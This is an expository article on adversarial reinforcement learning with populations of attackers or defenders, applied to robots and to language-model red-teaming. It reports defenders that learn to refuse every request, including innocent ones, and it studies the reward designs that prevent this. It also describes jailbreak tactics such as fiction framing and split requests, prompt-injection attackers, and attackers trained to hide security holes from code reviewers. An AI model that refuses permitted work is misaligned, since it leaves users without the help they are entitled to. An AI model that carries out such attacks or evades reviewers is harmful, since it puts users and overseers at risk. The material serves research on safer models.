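# Training several attackers or several defenders against each other in adversarial reinforcement learning

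## Attackers, defenders and what it means to add more of them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it does more of what scored well. Adversarial reinforcement learning trains two sides against each other. The attacker (red team) earns reward when the defender fails, and the defender (blue team) earns reward for withstanding the attacks while still doing its task. Roboticists took up the method to get controllers that still work in conditions their simulators leave out, and AI companies now use it to make language models harder to manipulate. Each side usually has one agent, but some researchers put several on one side or both, mostly for reasons from game theory.

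### A robot in the wind

A simulated robot learning to walk east reads the angles and speeds of its joints at each instant and sets how hard to drive each motor. Its policy is the rule that turns these readings into motor commands, and in practice this is a neural network. An episode is one attempt, which lasts until the robot falls or reaches a time limit. The return is the total reward over the episode, though many algorithms count later rewards slightly less than early ones.

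In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged walker against an attacker with its own network, which applied forces to both of the walker's feet. At every step the attacker's reward was the negative of the walker's. They added the attacker because simulators get friction and mass slightly wrong, and such errors act on the body much like an extra force. A robot that stays up under the worst pushes should therefore also stay up on ice. The walker and the attacker took turns learning, starting with the walker, while the other's policy stayed frozen. The amount of force the attacker was allowed to use set the difficulty. With no force this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with too much the walker can never succeed.

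Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the same contest with a learned wind that blows from the north or the south. (In their experiments the attacker adds its own signal to the robot's motor commands.) Because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the contest is a zero-sum game. Write θ for the defender's policy, ω for the attacker's, and h(θ, ω) for the defender's expected return when the two meet. The training problem is then

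$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega)$$

The inner part of the formula selects, for each possible defender, the attacker that hurts it most. The outer part then selects the defender whose worst case is least bad.

### A chatbot and its attacker

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same structure to a chatbot. The attacker receives a seed request, harmful or innocent, and rewrites it. The defender replies, and automatic classifiers judge whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains reward for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one, and loses it for answering a harmful request or refusing an innocent one. The attacker's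 game reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can win by drawing out a harmful reply or by tricking the defender into refusing an innocent request. Without innocent seeds, the defender could score perfectly by refusing everything. One network plays both roles under different instructions, but the game still has only one attacker and one defender.

The walking robot and the wind act at the same time, whereas the chatbot sees the attack before it answers. *MAGIC* (2026) therefore treats red teaming as a sequential game in which the attacker moves first. The attacker's and chatbot's rewards are also rarely exact opposites. For example, Liu and colleagues give the attacker an additional reward for keeping the intent of the seed request, which does not reduce the defender's reward. For language models, the max-min formula is therefore an idealisation, though still useful.

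### What rock-paper-scissors shows

Both cases are forms of self-play, in which agents learn by playing against themselves, copies of themselves or other opponents that are also learning. The strengths and limits of self-play are easiest to see in a game with three moves. The table gives the defender's return.

| Defender plays | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper | Attacker plays scissors |
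|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent. Against a defender that always plays rock, the attacker's best response is paper, and the defender's return is −1. The defender also gets −1 if it always plays paper or always plays scissors, so the max-min formula gives −1 when restricted to fixed choices. Training each side against the other's latest policy only produces a cycle in which paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each new policy beats the previous one, but neither side improves overall. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to self-play's assumption that beating the latest opponent means beating the earlier ones too. Cycling remains a concern in robotics.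 *AgilePE* (2026), which studies drones that chase one another, lists it among the known failures of simple self-play.

The way out is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over policies. A defender that plays each move a third of the time has an expected return of (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 whatever the attacker does. With distributions p and q in place of single policies, the problem becomes

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\ \omega\sim q}\,[\,h(\theta,\omega)\,]$$

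and its value in rock-paper-scissors rises from −1 to 0. When both sides play thirds, neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, by the minimax theorem, and La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, apply that theorem to a chatbot and an attacker talking over several turns. No such guarantee covers single fixed policies.

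Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, a chatbot defender's reply to any prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. If a bare refusal scores zero, the defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score cannot be below zero. If some prompt did push the score below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium. The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact one is hard in practice. It also does not guarantee that the chatbot is useful. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the reward counts only safety, a defender that refuses everything is already optimal.

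Exploitability measures how far a policy is from this ideal. It is the amount that an opponent trained against the fixed policy can gain beyond what it would get at equilibrium. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A defender that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to an attacker that always plays paper. Nobody can check every possible attacker against something as complicated as a walking robot. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) therefore train an opponent by search and reinforcement learning and record how well it does. The result is a lower bound, since a better-trained opponent might gain more. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) also measure how long a new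 opponent must train to overtake the policy. They trained policies by self-play for 25 million steps in Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents tag each other with light beams. New attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to overtake those policies.

The case for several agents starts with the mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can form one by keeping three policies, one for each move, and drawing one at random before every game. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaces the moves with whole neural networks, and uses reinforcement learning to add new networks that respond to the current mixture. A single network could also randomise by itself, which would be enough in rock-paper-scissors but usually isn't over a long episode. For example, a wind that picks a new random direction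 at every instant mostly cancels itself out, while a wind whose direction is drawn once per episode keeps pushing the same way.

However, the number of agents in a set is a poor guide to its value. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors does not change their measure of the strategies a population covers. Adding any agent whose results match some mixture of the others' also leaves the measure unchanged. Ten attackers that have all learned to blow from the north therefore cover no more than one of them does.

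### How the networks learn

Most of the systems above adjust their networks by policy gradients. The basic update, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it apart from a discount factor, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k} (G_k - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here π is the policy, a and s are the action and the situation at step k, G is the return from that step on, η is a small step size and b is the baseline, a value that G is compared with. The difference G − b is the advantage. The update makes the action more likely in that situation when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, and that a good baseline makes individual updates less noisy. Suppose an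 attacker makes four attempts, of which one succeeds with a return of 1 and three fail with a return of 0, and the baseline for each attempt is the mean return of the other three. The success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

### Four arrangements with more agents

"More agents per side" can mean at least four things, and the rewards work differently in each.

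Vinitsky and colleagues train several attackers, each a separate network with its own random starting weights. Before each episode, the program picks one attacker at random to act on the robot. That attacker's reward is the negative of the robot's return. Each attacker learns only from the episodes it played, while the robot learns from all of them. The attackers get no reward for being different from each other. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on the random starting weights and noise in the updates to make the attackers differ, and they expect the attackers to end up identical where the robot has only one way to fail.

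The reverse arrangement has one attacker face several defenders, again one at a time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large run of this kind at OpenAI. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a file, to try to get the agent to obey them. Each training case pairs the attacker with one defender from a varied group, and the attacker and defenders all keep learning. The attacker earns a reward when its attack works, but gets zero if the attack broke the rules of the exercise. The defender is rewarded both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task. The defenders are varied so that the attacker learns to probe each model for its particular weaknesses rather than memorise the quirks of one. OpenAI later used the attacker in training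 GPT-5.6.

Extra agents can also serve as a yardstick for their own side. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train four attackers that edit software so as to hide a security hole, and four defenders that review the edits. An attacker earns nothing unless its edit does the programming job it was meant to do and a real exploit then succeeds against it; beyond that, it earns more the less the reviewers notice. (On some assignments it must make a harmless edit instead, and then it earns more the more suspicious the reviewers are.) Defenders earn reward for correct verdicts and pay for false alarms. What the extra agents change is the baseline. The program gives m agents in the same role the identical assignment against the identical frozen opponents, and compares each agent's return R with the average of its peers':

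$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i} R_k$$

If two attackers score 0.7 and 0.4 on the same assignment, their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. An easy assignment raises both scores without changing the difference, so neither attacker gets credit for being given an easy one. The peers never play against each other, and no agent's reward depends on what its peers do. This arrangement is easy to combine with the others. In the same system, every edit goes to all four defenders, and the program averages their verdicts.

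A team is several agents acting together in the same episode. Two winds might push the robot at once, or several accounts might each send the chatbot a harmless-looking piece of one harmful request. In the simplest version, the members share one reward, which makes it hard to tell which of them earned it. La Malfa and colleagues, who study such split requests, note that fully coordinated attackers can be treated as a single coalition attacker. A well-coordinated team therefore gives the defender one opponent that can do more at once, but it does not by itself supply the alternatives that a mixed strategy needs.

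### Cost and stability

Whether adding attackers or defenders is worthwhile depends on whether it produces better agents for the same total amount of training and whether it makes learning less stable. "Better" can mean a defender that withstands attackers it did not train against while still performing its task, or an attacker that succeeds against defenders it did not train against.

Researchers measure the amount of training differently, so comparisons between a population and a single opponent need care. Vinitsky and colleagues hold the total number of simulation steps constant, so each of five attackers gets about a fifth of the practice that a lone attacker would. Czempin and Gleave train every agent for the same number of steps, which avoids under-trained opponents, but a run with n opponents takes n + 1 times as much compute as self-play. Pahwa and colleagues count the edits that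 attackers write and the system builds and tests, the slowest part of their training, and allow 2,000 per run. If a population wins only when every member gets full-length training, the extra practice may be the reason.

As for stability, each learner is part of the environment that the others are learning about, so that environment keeps changing. Lanctot and colleagues point out that many algorithms lose their convergence guarantees for this reason. The problem arises even with one attacker and one defender. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes attackers that learn faster than the robot they are disturbing, push too hard and destabilize the training. Adding learners adds more sources of change, but when a defender meets ten attackers in turn, a sudden change in one of them affects only about a tenth of the defender's episodes. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether adding learners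 should make training more or less stable.

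## Why one attacker and one defender become passive or repetitive

Training one attacker against one defender can stall in several ways. The defender may learn to refuse everything. The attacker may find no attack that works, and so learn nothing, or it may find one that works and keep repeating it. These failures have different causes, and adding agents can help with only some of them.

### A defender that refuses everything

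A short proof shows that refusing everything is optimal when only safety counts. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues give the defender −1 when a conversation with a malicious user ends in harm and 0 when it does not, and they assume that a defender that refuses at every turn never causes harm. Such a defender scores 0, the highest possible score, against every attacker. The attacker also earns the same whatever it does, so refusing everything forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy.

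Adding attackers leaves this argument intact. Suppose the defender meets attackers ω₁ to ωₙ with probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Write h for the defender's expected score, as before, and θ_ref for the policy of refusing everything. Then for every other policy θ,

$$\sum_{i} q_i\,h(\theta_{\text{ref}},\omega_i) \;=\; 0 \;\ge\; \sum_{i} q_i\,h(\theta,\omega_i)$$

Every term on the left side is zero and no term on the right side can be positive, so refusing everything is a best response to any mixture of attackers, regardless of their number or variety. This also holds for attackers that work as a team, since no combination of messages gets harm out of a defender that always refuses. More defenders would not help either, because each of them would face the same reward. A more varied set of attackers could even make the problem worse, because every new attack that gets through makes answering riskier,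 while refusing still carries no penalty.

Training can leave a model refusing almost every prompt that sounds dangerous, including innocent ones. Liu and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. LLM-LAT removed nearly all harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. But the model also went from answering 92.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of innocent prompts that sound dangerous, to answering 0.4%.

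### Paying the defender to answer

The remedy is a reward that also scores replies to innocent requests. Liu and colleagues' reward, described above, has one part for harmless replies and another for correctly choosing whether to refuse or answer, each with an adjustable size. Suppose each part is worth +1 or −1, and let b be the share of requests that are innocent. A defender that handles every request correctly averages 2. One that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests and 0 on innocent ones, so it averages 2 − 2b. The two defenders tie if no requests are innocent. When half are innocent, as among Liu and colleagues' seeds, refusing everything lowers the average by one point.

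A real defender, however, makes mistakes, and each harmful request it answers scores −2 instead of +2. If half the requests are innocent and the defender answers all of those plus a share e of the harmful ones, its average score is 2 − 2e, compared with 1 for refusing everything. This beats refusing everything only if e is below one half. A population that included a very strong attacker early on could raise e above that and make the defender passive again, unless innocent requests carried more weight.

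The innocent requests also have to come from outside the game. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplified game behind Liu and colleagues' safety theorem. In that game a harmful reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe and useful reply can score more than 0. An attacker that can send any prompt has no reason to send one that the defender could answer usefully, since that would let the defender score above 0. It sends only prompts on which the defender can do no better than refuse. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers both a defender that refuses everything and one that refuses only harmful requests and answers the rest well. These defenders differ only on innocent prompts, which the attacker never sends, so they get the same score.

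In training, Liu and colleagues add innocent seeds to this bare game, and a bonus for keeping the seeds' intent, so that the attacker cannot simply avoid innocent requests. They interpret such bonuses as constraints on the game: the attacker must still be able to write innocent prompts, and the defender must not refuse innocent queries. They argue that their theorem then applies unchanged. But the proof relies on the defender being able to switch to refusing everything, which the new constraint forbids. The argument therefore needs at least the further assumption that some permitted defender never gives a harmful reply. In this version, the defender is useful because of the constraint rather than equilibrium itself.

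Innocent seeds worked well for some models and less well for others. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders on innocent requests phrased to look harmful, from the WildJailbreak collection. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, another open model, answered between 96.6% and 97.9% of them after training, compared with 99.2% before. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% when it trained by self-play without first reasoning in private. The full method, which adds both private reasoning and training on ordinary conversations, raised this to 93.6%, so the private reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

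In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues trained on multi-turn conversations, with 815 malicious seeds and 900 innocent ones, and refusals of innocent requests still rose. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against their Qwen defender fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of innocent requests rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma, Google's open model, refusals rose by more than attack success fell. Attack success went from 42.1% to 36.2%, and innocent refusals from 0.1% to 10.6%. Some of Gemma's apparent gain in safety may be a greater readiness to refuse.

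Sometimes the defender cannot do better because it lacks information. The same message can be innocent in one conversation and complete a harmful plan in another. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the current message must refuse it in both cases to never fail. Changing the reward cannot remove this trade-off, but giving the defender a memory of earlier messages can. They also propose a different objective, which is to choose the defender that is most helpful in the worst case from among those that never fail. Under this objective, a defender that refuses everything would rank below any safe defender that gives useful answers.

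### An attacker with nothing to learn from

The attacker's version of passivity comes from how it learns. Several of these systems use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker makes several attempts at the same task and the program compares each attempt with the group's average. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used groups of 16, with a reward r of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of attempt i is

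$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ_r its standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. A group in which all 16 fail teaches the attacker nothing, as in the earlier example with four attempts, and neither does one in which all 16 succeed.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both successes and failures is

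$$1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$$

This chance is about 81% when p is 0.1, but only 15% when p is 0.01 and 1.6% when p is 0.001. Groups of 64 would raise it to 47% at p = 0.01, but would require four times as many attempts. An attacker that starts out weak therefore improves slowly, because it learns nothing from most of its attempts.

Tava's experiment shows the effect. In each of three runs, the attacker wrote a group of 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests before every update. The median success rate rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three, while the share of groups with a learning signal rose from 39% to 89%. If all requests were equally hard, the formula would give about 50% and nearly 100%, but uneven difficulty lowers the share. For example, an attacker that never succeeds on half the requests and succeeds 8.4% of the time on the other half also averages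 4.2%, but only about 38% of its groups carry a signal.

The formula is symmetric, so an attacker that succeeds 99% of the time learns as rarely as one that succeeds 1% of the time. It also applies to a defender that trains on groups of replies scored as success or failure. This makes it hard for a defender that refuses everything to change. The attacker never succeeds against it, so all the attacker's attempts earn the same reward and give it nothing to learn from. If only harmful requests count, the defender's refusals also all earn the same reward, and both sides stop learning.

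A bonus that does not depend on success can make an attacker passive in a more literal sense. Liu and colleagues' attacker earns a bonus for keeping the seed's intent, whether or not the attack works. If the defender resists every attack, the attacker can affect only this bonus and a smaller reward for correct formatting. It could earn both by copying the seed word for word.

Partial credit is one way to restore a training signal. In *Reflections and Fragments*, a judge model scores how far each turn of a conversation advances the harmful goal, so two failed attacks can earn different rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also describes attackers that earn a reward at every turn, which helps them learn how to respond to the defender. A better starting attacker would also help, but removing a model's safety training is not enough to produce one, since *Learning to Attack and Defend*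 reports that uncensored models do not automatically attack well.

Some requests give no training signal to any attacker. La Malfa and colleagues wanted harmful goals that an attacker could split into harmless-looking pieces, so they had one model try to split each goal and another check whether the pieces still carried the original intent. Only 38.8% of about 40,000 goals from WildJailbreak passed. If a goal truly cannot be split, an attacker limited to this method will always fail, and ten such attackers would learn no more from it than one.

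When a goal is achievable but the defender is too strong, an attacker could still succeed sometimes if it also trained against a weaker or different defender. This is one argument for training an attacker against several defenders, as Wallace and colleagues did after preliminary runs with only one.

### An attacker that repeats itself

An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to keep more than one attack that works. Suppose one trick works 60% of the time against the current defender and another works 50% of the time. The attacker does best by using the first trick every time. Even if both worked equally often, alternating between them would earn no more than repeating one. Against a fixed defender, the first trick remains the best choice. A defender that learns can block it and force the attacker to look for another, which is the main reason to expect more variety from training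 both sides together.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training one attacker against a fixed defender and another by self-play, then giving each attacker 1,000 different seeds. The attacker trained against the fixed defender kept returning to the same ideas, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seeds had nothing in common. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of that attacker's attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% for the self-play attacker. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 for the attacker trained against the fixed defender and 4.6 for the self-play attacker. By a measure of similarity in meaning, the self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse.

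However, a learning defender was not enough by itself to keep attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step from self-play, attacks were less diverse than in any other version they compared. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the attacker being able to work out a new approach as well as having a reason to look for one.

Self-play also produced better defenders than training on a fixed set of attacks. On disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 14B was 74.2% before training. Training only the defender on fixed attacks lowered it to 51.4%, and self-play lowered it to 27.2%. The defender trained on fixed attacks had done almost perfectly during training, which suggests that it had learned those particular attacks rather than how to recognise new ones. Training several attackers or defenders is therefore worthwhile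 only if it works better than self-play with a single pair.

Tava instead measured how the variety of a co-trained attacker's attacks changes from its starting point. The experiment tried to reproduce a loss of diversity reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once. The defender learned to prefer a short refusal over each harmful answer that an attack had drawn out, and to prefer an answer over a refusal on innocent requests. This limited the defender's passivity. At every test, it refused at most two more of 56 innocent prompts than it had before training.

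To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests outside the training set and measured how much the attacks on each request differed in meaning. It then divided the result by the same figure for the untrained attacker to get the share of diversity retained. After 24 attacker updates, the attackers in the three runs had retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their diversity. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from 4% to 85% in one run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others.

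Diversity declined unevenly. In the first run, it rose to 1.41 times its starting level after one update and stayed above the starting level for eight updates. It later fell to 0.66 times the starting level, rose to 0.83 after two more updates, and then fell again. In the second run, diversity reached 1.66 times its starting level after two updates. Researchers who stopped after a few updates could have concluded that co-training makes attackers more varied.

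Part of the decline may have occurred because the attacks grew longer. Even the untrained attacker's longer attacks resembled each other more than its short ones did. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The runs also ended early, partly for budget reasons and after Tava had seen that diversity was low, so the reported uncertainty is probably too small. But the drop appeared in nearly every request, and near-duplicates rose from under 5% of pairs to between 13% and 21%.

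Liu and colleagues' self-play attacker was more varied than one trained against a fixed defender, while Tava's co-trained attackers were less varied than before training. These results are compatible, because a learning defender could slow the loss of variety without stopping it. Tava did not train an attacker against a fixed defender, so the experiment cannot show whether co-training slowed the loss or caused some of it. The two studies also used different models and training methods.

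Tava's three runs each had their own random seed and defender, yet all three attackers ended up relying most on presenting the harmful request as fiction or a hypothetical. An automatic classifier assigned 79%, 63% and 32% of the final successes to this family of tricks. In the third run, another 30% used an innocent-looking backstory. Separate training therefore produced some variety, but less than one might hope for from three independent searches. Attackers that share a starting model and a reward for success may each find the same weakness. In a single population, a shared defender would see all their attacks and could block the common trick sooner.

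### One network in both roles

Liu and colleagues' single shared network saves memory, but every update to the attacker also changes the defender. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attacks. Let y_A be the attack, y_D the reply and r the defender's reward, with the attacker receiving −r. Adding the two policy-gradient updates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)\;-\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\big]$$

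When the defence holds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the attack less likely, so the network learns to avoid writing prompts it can already handle. When the attack works, r is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful reply less likely. La Malfa and colleagues expect these two effects to interfere and leave the network in a middle ground where it mostly agrees with itself, neither attacking nor defending well.

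When one network plays both roles, a small defender update changes the attacker's expected reward by roughly the step size times the inner product of the two roles' gradients. Training one role can therefore interfere with the other, but the effect is close to zero if the gradients point in unrelated directions. This might happen in a large network, which could learn two separate behaviours because it receives different instructions in each role. Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages separately for each role, and found this critical for getting one model to learn from opposite rewards.

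To solve this, La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and gave each role its own adapter, a small set of additional weights. The adapters increase the number of parameters by about 1% to 3%, and updating one does not change the other. They then compared both kinds of attacker on 100 harmful requests, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each attack had worked.

| Attack success rate | One shared network | Separate adapters |
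|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter attacker against the original model | 18% | 35% |
| 7-billion-parameter attacker against the original model | 9% | 24% |
| 3-billion-parameter attacker against the other method's defender | 6% | 17% |
| 7-billion-parameter attacker against the other method's defender | 6% | 18% |

Separate adapters gave stronger attackers in every comparison, but conflicting gradients may not fully explain this, because the two methods also differ in how much of the model they change. According to GPT-5.4's reading of the transcripts, the smaller shared-network attacker often failed to write an attack and gave advice on improving the prompt instead. Changing all the weights of a small model may have damaged its basic abilities, which freezing the weights preserves. A natural control would be a single adapter shared by both roles.

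The results for defenders are more mixed. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter defender with its own adapter and 15.6% of the time against the shared network. The two methods tied at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the shared network did better, at 5.6% compared with 9.3%. This pattern would make sense if larger networks can keep the roles apart without separate adapters, but three model sizes are too few to establish that.

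Adapters can also fail outright. One run with the 7-billion-parameter model seemed to be going well after 50 steps, with a HarmBench attack success rate of 19.4%. By step 100 the rate had risen to 98.4%, and the model complied with only 3.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. La Malfa and colleagues say such collapses typically produce nonsense, such as long rows of exclamation marks. They avoided collapse in other runs with smaller adapters or different settings.

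*MAGIC* separates the roles completely by training two whole models, which uses more memory. Some separation of this kind is necessary for several attackers or defenders to be useful, because they need to be able to learn different things, and members that share the same weights and instructions have the same policy.

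## Training one defender against several attackers

A defender can learn to beat one attacker and still lose to another. The main argument for training against several attackers at once is that the defender should end up with fewer weaknesses for a new attacker to exploit.

### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated humanoid robots. In one of their games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both players by self-play for at least 680 million steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for only 20 million steps. The original blocker beat the runner in 47% of episodes, and the new one beat it in 86%.

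The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of episodes against the new blocker but did worse than before against the ordinary one, which now won 78%. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the blocker. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or applied no force won less than 1% of the time. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors: the ordinary blocker beats the blinded runner, the blinded runner beats the new blocker, and the new blocker beats the sighted runner, which has a slight edge over the ordinary blocker.

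Training the runner further against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary one. It forgot less when each episode used one of the two blockers at random, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of episodes, up from just under half before the retraining. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the newest blockers won at least as often as the first new blocker had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining did force the attacker to make contact, and Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing pool of opponents.

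Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *PATROL* that simply repeating the cycle of attack and retraining may not converge, even in simple zero-sum games. They also found that the policies it produced were still vulnerable.

### Several winds

Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), a 2020 method by Vinitsky and colleagues, trains all the attackers at the same time. The wind example shows why this might help. If a single attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to push back towards the north. It keeps pushing when the wind stops, so it may fall over, and a wind from the south would make a fall more likely still. When there are several attackers, another one can exploit this by blowing from the south, so the robot eventually has to learn to walk in both winds.

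With n attackers ω₁ to ωₙ, the training problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta,\omega_i)$$

The program is equally likely to pick any attacker for an episode, so all attackers have equal weight. An attacker's signal can be at most a quarter as strong as the robot's own motor commands. Training runs for 700 rounds, each simulating 100,000 steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At the end of each round, the robot learns from all the episodes and each attacker learns from its own.

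Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether the robots had learned to handle only their own attackers by swapping attackers between training runs with different random seeds. Robots trained against one attacker did well against that attacker and very badly against those from other runs. Robots trained against three did about equally well against their own attackers and those from other runs. This is encouraging, but each score in the three-attacker test is an average over three opponents, which could hide one that does serious damage. The attackers trained in threes could also be weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and answer it with tests that involve no attackers.

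Those tests changed the friction of the floor and of different body parts, in eight combinations that the robots had not trained on. The table gives returns averaged over ten training runs for a one-legged robot (Hopper), a two-dimensional, two-legged runner (Half-Cheetah) and a four-legged robot (Ant). The last column is for domain randomisation, which varies the robot's mass and friction at random between episodes and uses no attacker.

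| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training the defender against three attackers instead of one raised its return on Hopper by 75%, and training against five raised its return on Half-Cheetah by 13%. On Ant, three attackers raised the return by only 2%, and five didn't raise it at all. Vinitsky and colleagues also tried up to eleven attackers on Hopper, where the return rose with up to three attackers and generally declined beyond that.

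Training with a single attacker sometimes didn't help. On another set of simulators with altered mass and friction, Hopper scored 1,094 after training with one attacker and 1,182 after training with none. Pinto and colleagues had earlier found that training with one attacker made robots more robust. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the results differ because Pinto and colleagues chose by hand which parts of the body the attacker could push.

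### Up to eighty opponents

In 2022, Czempin and Gleave tested much larger populations and measured resistance to new attackers directly. They alternated between training all the opponents against a frozen defender and training the defender against all the frozen opponents. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. In Laser Tag, the populations had 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. They trained five defenders for each arrangement, then trained three new attackers against each finished defender.

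New attackers generally needed more steps to get ahead of defenders trained against larger populations, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the populations grew. A new attacker needed almost twice as many steps against a defender trained with 80 opponents as against one trained by self-play.

The ranking reversed when the attackers trained for longer. Those facing the population-trained defenders kept improving and eventually beat them on average, while those facing the self-play defenders got worse on average after about 20 million steps. By 50 million steps, self-play looked like the better defence. Czempin and Gleave think training an attacker against a self-play defender may be less stable. The attackers' scores against these defenders spread further apart over time, and some self-play defenders were hard to beat from the start. However, someone attacking a real system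 could save copies of the attacker during training and use the best one, so the later decline would give the self-play defender little protection.

Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. One player knows which it is, and the other has to find out by watching. Czempin and Gleave made the informed player the attacker and the uninformed player the defender. They also let the players send each other symbols that had no effect on the game or the score, because their attacks failed without them. In this game, training against two opponents made the defender much harder to beat than self-play did, but using 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. To gain an advantage over the defender, new attackers had to train for at least as many steps as it had.

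Czempin and Gleave suggest that the difference arises because Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If they are right, the number of attackers needed depends on how many distinct ways there are to attack, which could be small even in a game with complicated physics. Nobody knows how that number grows in harder tasks.

### Two ways to pay for attackers

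The two experiments may differ in how many attackers were useful partly because RAP splits a fixed amount of experience among its attackers, while Czempin and Gleave train every opponent in full.

| Experiment | Attackers | Training steps per attacker | Total training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 1 | 70 million | 70 million |
| RAP | 3 | about 23 million | 70 million |
| RAP | 11 | about 6 million | 70 million |
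| Czempin and Gleave | 2 | 25 million | 75 million |
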